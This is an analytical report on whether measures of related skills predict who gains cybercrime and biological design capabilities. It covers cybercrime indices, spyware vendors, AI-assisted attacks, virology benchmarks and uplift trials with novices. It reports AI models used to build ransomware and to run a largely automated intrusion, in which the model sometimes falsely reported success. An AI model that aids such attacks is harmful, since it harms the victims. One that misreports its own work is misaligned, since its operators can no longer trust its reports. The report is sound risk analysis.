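Between March and October 2021, 92 investigators and intelligence specialists completed the survey. All had worked on cybercrime for at least five years. They could name up to five countries as the most significant sources of each of five types of profit-driven crime: technical products and services (such as writing malicious software for sale), attacks and extortion, data and identity theft, scams, and money laundering. They then rated the offenders in each named country from 1 to 10 for impact, professionalism and technical skill.

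A country's score for one type of crime combines its average rating $\bar{r}$ with the number of experts who named it, $n$:

$$S = 10 \times \bar{r} \times \frac{n}{92}$$

If 46 of the 92 experts name a country and rate it 8 out of 10 on average, it scores 40 out of 100. Russia scored 82 for technical products, so at least 76 experts must have named it, since no rating can exceed 10.

The experts named 97 countries in total, but a few dominate. Russia, Ukraine, China, the United States, Nigeria and Romania are in the top ten for every type of crime. The table lists the index's top eight countries with their software complexity, which Juhász and colleagues calculated for 126 countries from 2020 GitHub data. These complexity scores are in standard deviations from the average country, not on the −1 to 1 scale used earlier for Russia.

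| Country | Overall index | Technical products | Scams | Software complexity | Software rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 58.4 | 82.2 | 21.7 | 1.53 | 16 |
| Ukraine | 36.4 | 53.0 | 11.2 | 0.9–1.0 | 36 |
| China | 27.9 | 40.2 | 15.8 | 1.35 | 24 |
| United States | 25.0 | 27.6 | 22.7 | 1.70 | 6 |
| Nigeria | 21.3 | 7.9 | 52.2 | −0.16 | 65 |
| Romania | 14.8 | 17.8 | 13.2 | 1.34 | 26 |
| North Korea | 10.6 | 8.7 | 2.2 | not listed | – |
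| United Kingdom | 9.0 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 1.69 | 8 |

At first sight, this supports the first position. Russia, Ukraine, China and Romania all have well above average software complexity and score higher for technical products than for scams. Nigeria has below average software complexity and leads the world in scams, which depend more on persuasion than on code.

The match is much weaker if one starts from the software scores. Germany has the highest software complexity but is not in the index's top 15. Of the 15 countries with the most complex software, only the United States and the United Kingdom are, and a random list of 15 would include one or two. The top 36 countries for software complexity, a list that ends with Ukraine, include seven of the index's top 15, while a random list of 36 would include four on average. A random list would include at least seven about 6% of the time, and ending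 the list at Ukraine makes the match look stronger than it is.

Even among the countries near the top of the index, there is little sign that software skill matters especially for technical crime. For the 14 of the top 15 that have a software score, the rank correlation between software complexity and technical products is 0.54, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation for scams is almost as high, at 0.48, although scams need much less programming. Something more general, such as the size of a country's online population, may explain both correlations.

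Indonesia and Romania have almost identical software complexity (1.32 and 1.34), and Indonesia has many times more people, yet only Romania is in the index's top 15. An agency could not have distinguished the two countries by their software scores alone.

The comparison uses software complexity, which describes a country's whole range of programming specialities. A proper density score for attack software might do better. The index records the opinions of experts, mostly Europeans and North Americans, who may judge a country by an outdated reputation. Both sources are snapshots from about the same time, so they can show whether skilled countries have more cybercrime, but not whether countries that gain related skills later become new sources of it.

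An agency computing density for attack software would have to choose how to group programming languages, and that choice can change the results. When Juhász and colleagues grouped languages by their design instead of by which ones programmers use together, the plain estimate of density's effect on entry fell from 0.154 to 0.013, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on exits remained.

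One type of cybercrime may be a better predictor of another. The same ten countries lead in technical products, such as malicious software, and in attacks and extortion. If a top-ten place counts as specialisation, the product-space formula gives the two types a proximity of 1. This makes sense if the people who write malicious software work near the people who use it. But the same experts rated both types, so a country's general reputation could also produce this overlap.

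### Skilled people without good jobs

Romania seems to differ from Germany in what skilled people can do with their skills. In Worldcrunch's *Shadows and light in the world of Romanian hackers*, a former police chief in the town of Alexandria describes the young people who met in the town's only internet café in the mid-1990s. They were good at science and computing but had no job prospects, and some turned to crime. Romania had invested heavily in computer science under the communist dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, so it had skilled people before it had an industry to employ them.

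A Belfer Center report on organised cybercrime gives a similar explanation for India, which has more technically skilled people than technical jobs. It attributes Nigeria's cybercrime to poverty and unemployment in general, which fits the country's lead in scams. If this is right, the agency should look for countries with more skilled people than jobs for them. It would worry more about a country that trains 50,000 programmers a year and employs 20,000 of them than about one that trains 100,000 and employs them all, although the second would have the higher density.

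Skills and unemployment still don't explain why crime concentrates in particular towns. A 2017 study published by Oxford University Press describes how online fraud grew in Râmnicu Vâlcea, a Romanian town that journalists nicknamed "Hackerville". Criminals there worked with people they knew from school or the neighbourhood and taught newcomers the trade, and some paid corrupt officials for protection. One interviewee said a scam had spread from neighbour to neighbour "like a disease", according to the University of Oxford's report on the research.

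This is tacit knowledge, much like what Hidalgo and Hausmann describe in legal industries. But the knowledge was more about fraud than programming, and "Fraudville" would have been a more accurate nickname, according to the Oxford University Press article. A network built from code or export data would miss both this knowledge and corruption, which also matters.

These accounts also come from places that researchers visited because they were already known for cybercrime. There may be many towns with unemployed programmers and corrupt police where cybercrime did not develop. Testing the explanation requires a regression across many countries that predicts the index from skills, jobs and corruption.

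Bruce and colleagues ran regressions only to check for bias among the experts, who gave slightly higher ratings to countries where they lived or held citizenship, though not consistently. In the University of Oxford's *World-first 'Cybercrime Index' ranks countries by cybercrime threat level*, Miranda Bruce said the next stage was to test the theory about skilled workers with few jobs. The researchers also hope to identify countries that may become cybercrime hubs, which is close to what the agency wants.

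*Exploring the global geography of cybercrime and its driving forces* examines possible causes using a different outcome, where the internet addresses involved in cybercrime are located. Most of these addresses are in high-income regions. But a criminal in Romania can control hijacked computers in the United States, so the addresses show where attackers find machines to use. An agency that relied on them to find attackers would watch rich countries with many computers, even if the attackers were elsewhere.

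### North Korea and the spyware market

North Korea is the hardest case for anyone who forecasts from public data. The survey's instructions excluded state hackers, yet North Korea came seventh overall and third for attacks and extortion, behind Russia and Ukraine. This is probably because its state hackers steal for money. In 2024, a United Nations panel said it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. The FBI said North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

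The country is missing from the GitHub ranking and exports very little, so its density score would be unavailable or close to zero even if its hackers have related skills. The government trained these hackers because it needed foreign money that sanctions made hard to earn in other ways. The motive came first and led to the skills, as it did in the countries that built power reactors after starting a weapons programme. Relatedness might describe these hackers well if the agency could observe their training, but that would require intelligence sources.

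Other governments buy attack tools they cannot make, such as commercial spyware, which secretly collects data from a target's phone or computer. In *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot (2023) counted 74 governments, nearly two in five worldwide, that had contracted with companies for spyware or digital forensics tools between 2011 and 2023. The count somewhat overstates the spread of attack tools because it includes forensics tools, which police use on phones they have already seized.

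There are far fewer sellers. *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (2024), by Jen Roberts and colleagues at the Atlantic Council, a research institute, identified 49 spyware vendors, with clusters in Israel, Italy and India. Feldstein and Kot found that 56 of the 74 buyers had used companies based in or connected to Israel.

Relatedness may help explain where spyware sellers are based. Italy, Israel and India rank 9th, 28th and 33rd for software complexity, all in the top third of countries. Relatedness is of little use for predicting the buyers, who need money, a reason to spy and a willing vendor. An agency tracking spyware would learn more from the sales records of 49 companies than from data on programming skills in 190 countries.

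A government that buys spyware depends on the vendor, because phone makers keep fixing the flaws that spyware relies on. If the government loses the vendor's support, it will probably lose the capability before long, whereas North Korea's hackers can replace their own tools.

Ordinary criminals can buy help as well. *The Cybercrime Industry* (Lusthaus, 2025) draws on almost 250 interviews in 20 countries with police, security professionals and former cybercriminals. It describes an industry in which coders, managers, street criminals and their protectors specialise and trade with one another, often under false names. Lusthaus finds this puzzling, because one would expect people who can neither identify nor sue their partners to work alone or in very small groups. Online marketplaces reduce the problem by tracking members' reputations and settling disputes.

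With such a market, a group that is good at laundering money can take part in a technical crime without employing a programmer. Relatedness may help to predict where the programmer lives, but it will not help to locate the customers, who may be in a different country.

### What AI has changed since 2025

AI could change this pattern by replacing the hired programmer. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a seller based in Britain with little coding skill had used Claude, its AI model, to develop ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. The seller offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200, and apparently could not have built the main parts without Claude. The seller gained a capability without having the related skills, which the first position implies should be rare.

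A skilled group has also used Claude. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the model against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions. The model's output sometimes included false reports of success, so the operators needed to check it.

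In its October 2025 threat report, OpenAI concluded from its own cases that attackers were using AI to do familiar things faster and had not gained new kinds of attack from its models.

The number of attacks then seems to have grown sharply in autumn 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said, without giving figures, that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent of these hacking programs.

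Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's chief executive had warned of a coming "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws, but experts had not yet seen attackers' use of them rise to match. Both statements can be true, because attacks that use AI can increase faster than total attacks if some attackers are only switching methods.

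Figures from Japan suggest a real increase in breaches. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than 7. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. But one attack on a shared supplier can lead dozens of its customers to file reports, so the number of attackers may have grown much less than the number of reports.

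### More attackers or better attackers

Incidents can rise because more people are attacking, because the same people are attacking more often, or because they succeed more often. The difference matters for a watch list. Suppose there are 100 skilled groups and 1,000 novices, and each makes ten attempts a year. Skilled groups succeed 20% of the time and novices 1%.

| What changes | Successes by skilled groups | Successes by novices | Total | Skilled groups' share |
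|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 100 | 300 | 67% |
| Three times as many novices | 200 | 300 | 500 | 40% |
| Skilled groups succeed twice as often | 400 | 100 | 500 | 80% |
| Everyone makes twice as many attempts | 400 | 200 | 600 | 67% |

The second and third rows have the same total, so an agency that counted only incidents could not tell them apart. Yet a list of skilled groups would cover 40% of the successful attacks in one case and 80% in the other. The Japanese figures and the NCSC's "marked rise" therefore cannot show whether related skills have become more or less important. To find out, an agency would need to know who carried out a sample of the attacks and what those attackers could do before they had AI.

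The NCSC's description mostly suggests more attacks of a familiar kind. Attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and good basic security would have prevented nearly all the cases the agency had seen. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise predicts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals. Yet the agency also calls the new programs "an uplift in capability", because they search more thoroughly than a person and learn from failures immediately. Even without new techniques, a more thorough attacker will sometimes break into a system that a less patient one would have left alone.

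Whether novices or skilled groups gain more from AI probably depends on the target. A novice with AI may now do almost as well as an expert against an organisation that neglects basic security, because such an attack never needed the expert's extra skill. Attacking a well-defended organisation still requires someone to choose a promising approach, notice when the model is wrong and avoid detection. The NCSC says that attacks with the current programs are noisy and easy to spot, which should hurt novices most because they are less able to hide their attacks.

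The known cases can't settle the question, because they include only attacks that somebody detected. Novices make more mistakes and are probably easier to detect, so AI companies' reports may exaggerate their share. A state group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines would not appear in those reports. Controlled trials that gave the same tasks to novices and experts, with and without AI, would be better evidence than any count of incidents.

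This suggests that relatedness can help the agency with only part of the problem. The people most able to damage a power grid or a well-run bank are still likely to come from places with strong programmers, or from a state that has trained its own. But so many people can already attack poorly defended hospitals or small companies that ranking countries would do little to narrow the list of possible attackers.

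For those attacks, the lag between closed and open-weight models is probably a better warning. Epoch AI puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber tasks, so open-weight models should match the best publicly available models of December 2026 by the middle of 2027. Some attackers will not have to wait that long, because they already buy resold access to closed models.

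## Who gains biological design ability

A cyberattack can be carried out entirely in software, but a biological design has to be made in a laboratory before it can be used. Relatedness might therefore predict who can do the laboratory work, even if it cannot predict who has the design. Whether that would help the agency depends on how hard the laboratory work remains for someone with a good AI model.

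### From a design file to a physical result

A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as the sequences and shapes of proteins. Some predict how a change to a protein would affect its shape or function. Others propose new designs, such as a protein that sticks to a chosen target and might work as a drug. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 biology-related models released since September 2024, nearly half of them for designing proteins or small molecules. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, far fewer than the 3 trillion of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of good data limits these tools more than computing power does.

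General chatbots mostly give advice. AI agents can also plan a task and operate other software, which might include a biological design tool that the user doesn't know how to run. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, examines the risks of combining agents with such tools.

The path from an idea to a physical result mixes digital work, services and work by hand.

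| Stage | How an actor gets it done | What may hold the actor back |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, planning and design | Downloaded tools or a subscription | Telling good output from bad |
| Making DNA, routine tests | Bought as a service | Money, and a supplier that may refuse |
| Growing, testing and fixing what fails | By hand in a laboratory | Practice, equipment and time |

Even the digital stage has limits. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, point out that designing a working protein, a whole genome, a living organism and a harmful organism are separate achievements. They found no published study in which researchers used AI to design a new human pathogen and confirmed in the laboratory that it worked. The closest result is 16 working AI-designed viruses that infect only bacteria.

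Some biologists doubt that these viruses were very new. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) compares the experiment to training a model on many copies of a famous poem, giving it the first line and asking for a poem on the same subject. A 2025 review by the US National Academies, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, found that biological models had limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. Even an actor with the best tools could not count on a new design working as intended.

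### Why past weapons programmes struggled

When the physician Amesh Adalja gave talks on biological weapons, audiences nearly always asked why nobody had carried out a large attack if the weapons were so easy to make. Adalja (2015) admits in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* that he usually had no answer that satisfied him. He did tell audiences that even small-scale production takes a lot of tacit knowledge, a point he credits to Kathleen Vogel's research on weapons programmes, but he found a fuller explanation in a 2014 book by the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley.

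*Barriers to bioweapons* draws on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She concluded that developing bioweapons was slow and expensive, and rarely produced what governments expected, however much they spent. Living organisms react to small differences in handling and behave unpredictably, so the work relies more than most on specialised knowledge.

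An earlier article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), reports that programmes could gather the necessary information and expertise and still fail. According to *Book review*, a summary of the book, they usually failed because they neither kept their tacit knowledge nor shared it well. The Arms Control Association's review says she contrasts the American programme before 1969, where scientists could pass on knowledge and solve problems creatively, with the Soviet programme after 1972, which kept knowledge in separate compartments.

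This history supports the first position's claim that know-how is scarce and hard to move, but it also shows a weakness in density. The Soviet Union had a great deal of related science. A density score treats abilities found in the same country as if people could combine them, but a secretive programme may prevent people from doing so.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, made the best-known failed attempt outside government to build biological weapons, in the early 1990s. It had money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training, but its attempts caused no known deaths. In 1995, it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon instead. Japan would have scored highly on any measure of related biology, so the country's expertise evidently did not reach the group in a usable form. But Aum is a single case from more than thirty years ago.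 Either poor management or a lack of skill could explain its failure, and an AI model could help more with the lack of skill.

### Why the barrier may be falling

Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, think people overrate the protection that tacit knowledge provides. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia et al. (2026) argue that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to carry out a whole procedure and recognise common failures in weeks to months. Learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years of experience, but they argue that the simplest forms of misuse would not require that skill.

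If they are right, density can't narrow the agency's list much. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and most countries have at least thousands of people with basic laboratory training. If misuse does require expert judgement, far fewer people are capable of it, and they probably work in or near established research centres, where density should be more informative.

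AI might supply some of that judgement as a tutor, and laboratory robots might do some of the manual work. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high directed a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA correctly. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for a robot and other laboratory instruments. The researchers still designed the experiments, worked at the bench and judged the results. These experiments show that AI can reduce the work of trained people, which is easier than replacing their training. An actor would also have to buy the equipment and keep it running.

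People who lack the skills can also hire contract laboratories, whose staff have the tacit knowledge. The customer needs money and a willing seller, as a government does when it buys spyware. However, the customer must still know what to order and what to do with the result, and the contractor can ask questions. Some DNA suppliers also screen orders.

### Models against expert virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about laboratory methods and failed experiments. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3, the leading model in early 2025, answered 43.8% correctly. Virologists answering questions in their own areas of expertise scored 22.1%. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet, but could not consult AI models or colleagues.

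Newer models do better still. A related test covers human pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons, and the expert reference score is 31%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives scores for 13 models, ranging from 48.3% to 61%, with the Beam model scoring highest.

Models that anyone can download already had strong knowledge of virology in 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that all the models OpenAI tested, including two open-weight ones, beat the human average of 40% on a set of 350 virology questions. But on a test of finding serious errors in laboratory procedures, all of them scored below the median expert, who got 42%.

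*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee et al., 2026) found that many biology test questions no longer help distinguish between models. Recent gains were mostly on difficult questions thought to matter for real risks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test closer to daily lab work, with 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI lists areas where the models still fall short.

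An AI model's high test scores don't show that a novice could get the same help from it, because experts write the questions in precise technical language. Trials with real users are better evidence of what novices can do with a model.

### Trials with novices

The two most informative trials used models from the first half of 2025 and had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use only the internet, while others also had models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten participants without a science background switched between the two conditions from task to task, and the other 47 stayed in one.

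Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. Novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score, though the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology problem. Both groups had received the key research paper, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI's usual advantage comes partly from finding the right source. The problem's instructions also left out a required section by mistake, which makes the result less reliable.

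The other trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory. The research group Active Site ran it from June to August 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours, with 153 people in the Boston area who had little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safety filters switched off.

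The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it.

| Task | Setting | Internet only | Internet and AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Computer | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Computer | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Keeping cells alive | Laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | not tested |
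| All three core tasks | Laboratory | 6.6% | 5.2% | not tested |

The laboratory trial could easily have missed a real benefit because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an analysis that combined all the tasks, the estimated success rate with AI was about 1.4 times the rate without it, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed, but they rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video conveys manual technique better than text.

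What held them back matters to the agency because better models might not help much if the problem was tacit knowledge. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the AI conversations and laboratory notebooks from one of the core tasks. The task began with a planning step that people could do at a desk. The original coding implied that 56 participants with AI got this step right and that 12 of them then succeeded in the laboratory, a rate of 21%. The notebooks showed that only 29 had worked from a correct plan, which raises the laboratory success rate to 41%.

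Many of the wrong plans came from bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes. Sixty participants with AI requested materials. If all of them had worked from a correct plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice the actual number. This estimate is probably too high, because people who find the right plan may also be better in the laboratory. Better advice would not have removed the whole barrier, since 17 of the 29 people with a correct plan still failed.

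AI developers run their own uplift studies, but most are small or limited to planning. Zhang and colleagues say that Anthropic's trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, and contributed to the company's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. They criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. Chan and colleagues describe a larger OpenAI study, in which 100 people gained at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit from the much older GPT-4.

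The newest models available during the Active Site trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived only in its last weeks. Developers have since released several newer generations of models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Both novice trials therefore give outdated estimates of what a novice could do in December 2026, and the laboratory result is more likely to be too low than too high.

### Who benefits most from the help

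In the earlier five-skill example, the stronger actor stayed well ahead if it gained more from AI than the weaker one. Chan and colleagues suggest that this could happen in biology, where someone with basic university training may benefit more from AI than a novice. An expert in a neighbouring field might use AI to fill a specific gap, while a specialist would mostly use it to work faster.

The Active Site trial found no evidence of this pattern. In the cell task, the only one with enough successes to analyse, participants' biology experience made no significant difference to how much AI helped. However, 84% of them scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience, so the trial mostly compared novices with slightly more experienced novices and can't show how either would compare with a trained biologist.

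Groups may also gain more from AI than individuals. Chan and colleagues argue that a lone actor would mainly get information, whereas an organised group could pool skills and equipment to act on it. AI may improve states' abilities by a smaller percentage because they start from a high level, but even a small improvement could matter more in a well-equipped laboratory.

### Where the tools are built and who can get them

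The broadest survey of these tools is the Global Risk Index, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports 1,131 tools from 76 countries, although Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107. The survey's researchers chose 57 of the most advanced tools, from 24 countries, for closer study.

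The index rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for case-by-case review, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Chan and colleagues report that the tools most relevant to misuse were no harder to get than the others, and that 61.5% of the potentially dangerous tools were fully open source, which works out to 8 of the 13.

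Open source can mean public code, open weights or both. In Epoch AI's database, 58% of models come with public code for running them, but only 23% have open weights. Someone with only the code must train the model again, which takes data and some skill. Just 3.2% of the models have any documented safeguards, and most of those are general chatbots from large companies. A few specialised tools are restricted. For example, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Google DeepMind offers its protein-design tool AlphaProteo only to selected researchers.

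Development is much more concentrated than access. The United States and China produce most of the models in Epoch AI's database, and the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and Switzerland follow with far fewer. Universities build most of the models, although companies build a larger share of the best-known ones. These patterns are approximate, because Epoch AI has location data for only about 72% of the models and knows little about what drug companies build in private. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes a science hub in Shanghai that combines molecular design, synthesis, and cell and animal studies in one place. A hub like this could give its members the files and the know-how to use them.

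Developers often build on one another's work. About a fifth of the models (253 of 1,196) are adapted from an earlier model, and 58 of those are based on the same family of protein models. Organisations in more than one country worked on about 29% of the models with known developers. A team can therefore produce a new design tool without the skills to build one from scratch, much as a company can assemble computers from imported parts.

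### Which stages relatedness may still predict

None of these studies tests whether specialisation in biotechnology predicts who will gain biological design ability, so the agency would have to infer the link. Relatedness is probably most useful for predicting who will make new design tools. The leading developers all have strong research in computing and the life sciences. But the United States and China lead in many fields because they are large, and the other leading countries are rich. Switzerland is better evidence for relatedness, because it has only about nine million people but a large pharmaceutical industry.

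The agency could test this with the Global Risk Index. By its count, 76 countries had already produced at least one tool, so predicting who will make a first tool is of limited use. It would be more useful to predict which of the other 52 will next produce one of the most advanced tools. The agency could rank those 52 by density and by number of biology researchers, then check which ranking predicted better. It would first need a full list of advanced tools, because the researchers chose the 57 tools partly for variety and may have left out countries that already had an advanced one.

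As with other software, relatedness should predict very little about who obtains biological design tools. The agency would learn more by tracking which dangerous tools developers release openly.

Using a design to produce something physical is the hardest stage to classify. Relatedness may still help at this stage, but the agency should measure it from laboratory fields such as virology and cell biology. If the score also included computing, a country with many programmers could rank highly even if few people there had grown a cell culture. Export data could also mislead, because a country can make and export large amounts of medicine designed elsewhere. Publications would measure the relevant skill more directly, though they would miss secret work.

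The number of working laboratories may also matter. Chan and colleagues warn about insiders, who already have training, materials and building access. A large country with thousands of laboratories has more potential insiders than a small one, even if the small one is more specialised in biology.

A new laboratory trial could show how long any of this will remain true. It would test current models with trained biologists and people from neighbouring fields, as well as novices. If biologists with AI still finished far more often than novices with AI, the agency would have good reason to keep measuring related skills. If the gap had nearly closed, the main constraint would be access to equipment and materials, so a count of laboratories and suppliers would be more useful than a density score.

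## Whether the measure works for organisations

A relatedness score describes a whole country, but particular teams write attack software or design organisms. A warning about a specific team would be more useful to the agency than one about a country, but harder to get right, because there are about 200 countries, while Italy alone has more than 70,000 exporting firms. Suppose 10 of 70,000 organisations are about to gain a capability. Even if the organisations the agency flagged were fifty times as likely as the average one to be among the 10, about 139 of every 140 flags would be wrong.

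The usual test of specialisation is also uninformative for firms. A product that makes up 10% of one firm's exports and 0.02% of all firms' exports has a specialisation ratio of 500. *Machine learning to assess relatedness* reports an average ratio of about that size for the products Italian firms export, compared with 2 for countries. A firm nearly always passes the threshold of 1 for any product it exports, so a table of firms mostly records which firms export a product, not which are unusually good at it.

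### Which businesses go together

Business researchers measured relatedness between firms' activities long before the product space existed. *Understanding corporate coherence* (Teece, Rumelt and colleagues, 1994) treats two industries as related if firms combine them more often than would happen by chance. A firm is coherent if its businesses are related in this sense. If $n_i$ of $N$ firms are in one industry and $n_j$ in another, about $n_i n_j / N$ firms would be in both by chance. The measure is the actual number minus this expected number, divided by the standard deviation.

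Suppose that 200 of 10,000 firms sell security software, 300 run data centres and 30 do both. By chance, an average of 6 firms would do both, with a standard deviation of about 2.4, so the actual number is 10 standard deviations above that average. The product-space formula does not subtract the overlap expected by chance, which can make common activities look related to everything.

Neffke and Henning (2013), in *Skill relatedness and firm diversification*, measured relatedness by job changes instead. People who change jobs tend to go where their skills are valued, so two industries that exchange many workers probably need similar skills. For example, if AI laboratories hire 2% of all job changers, we would expect them to hire about 20 of every 1,000 people who leave trading firms. If they hire 80, that is four times the expected number.

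Neffke, Otto and Weyh (2017) found that German workers' moves between industries were concentrated in a few industry pairs, a pattern that was stable over time and similar for different types of worker. Firms were far more likely to enter industries linked to their main business by these moves than industries linked to it by supply chains or official classifications.

Job changes give the agency more direct evidence of shared skills between two activities than exports do. But official employment records classify people by their employer's industry, and a new kind of laboratory may not have its own industry code for years.

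### A test on Italian firms

The Italian study tested whether a network built from country data can predict which new products firms will export. It used data up to 2012 on the exports of 71,826 firms in 1,233 product classes to predict their new exports in 2017. It trained a random forest on 20,000 firms, adjusted the model on another 20,000 and tested it on the rest.

Some of the country network's predictions were odd. For a jewellery firm that worked with coral, it predicted molluscs, because coastal countries often export both coral and molluscs. The random forest correctly predicted precious-metal jewellery.

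For a large kitchen manufacturer, the country network recommended newspapers. The firm's products included industrial ovens, which 29 countries exported. Thirty countries exported newspapers, and 18 of them also exported ovens, so the proximity between the two products is 18/30, or 0.60. Eighteen countries exported electric heaters, and 10 of them also exported ovens, for a proximity of 10/29, or 0.34. The random forest recommended heaters, which the firm was exporting by 2017.

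Newspapers scored well because countries that make complex products usually make simple ones too. Diversified countries export ovens and newspapers, and many less diversified countries also export newspapers, so a simple product overlaps with almost everything. Firms, by contrast, specialise, and a company that makes ovens has no particular reason to print newspapers. If the agency used a country network, it could wrongly conclude that a specialised biotechnology company was most likely to move into some common activity that many rich countries have.

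Models built from country data predicted firms' exports worse than ranking products by the firm's current specialisation ratio, while models built from firm data did much better. The precision and recall below are calculated from the study's counts of correct and incorrect predictions.

| Method, using data on firms | Best F1 | Precision | Recall | Precision in the top 1,000 | Share correct of five picks per firm |
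|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.166 | 13.4% | 21.7% | 39.9% | 26.4% |
| Product space, adjusted for diversification | 0.126 | 9.8% | 17.7% | 26.5% | 23.5% |
| Product space | 0.110 | 8.3% | 16.0% | 20.7% | 23.7% |
| Present specialisation ratio | 0.050 | 7.5% | 3.8% | 15.6% | 4.7% |

The product space predicts better than the present ratio for firms, although it predicted worse than a similar rule for countries. This is probably because most firms export none of a product they have not yet taken up, so the present ratio is zero for nearly every candidate and can barely rank them.

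Only about 0.18% of the possible cases were real entries, so the random forest's flags were right more than 70 times as often as random flags would have been. But most of the possible cases are very implausible, such as a jeweller starting to export tractors, and a model gets much of its score by ruling them out. The agency would already have ruled out the equivalent cases, and would want to know which of several hundred plausible software companies or laboratories to watch. The study's scores combine all products, so they do not show how well any method would do at choosing among those.

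The definition of entry was also looser than the one the same research group used for countries. A product that a firm exported in 2010, dropped in 2012 and resumed by 2017 would count as new, and such a return is probably easier to predict than a first entry.

The random forest trained on firms also beat the country product space at predicting countries' exports, but one trained on country data did better than both. The agency should therefore rank organisations using data on organisations, and countries using data on countries.

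### Who can move into electric vehicles

A new industry is a harder test, because its first entrants may come from outside the old one. BYD, the Chinese company that overtook Tesla in late 2024 as the largest maker of electric vehicles, began as a battery manufacturer. In *Predicting the Emergence of the EV Industry*, Ledebur, Bartuska and colleagues (2025) examined the industry using trade data for about 5,000 products and a database of 62,198 car-parts suppliers.

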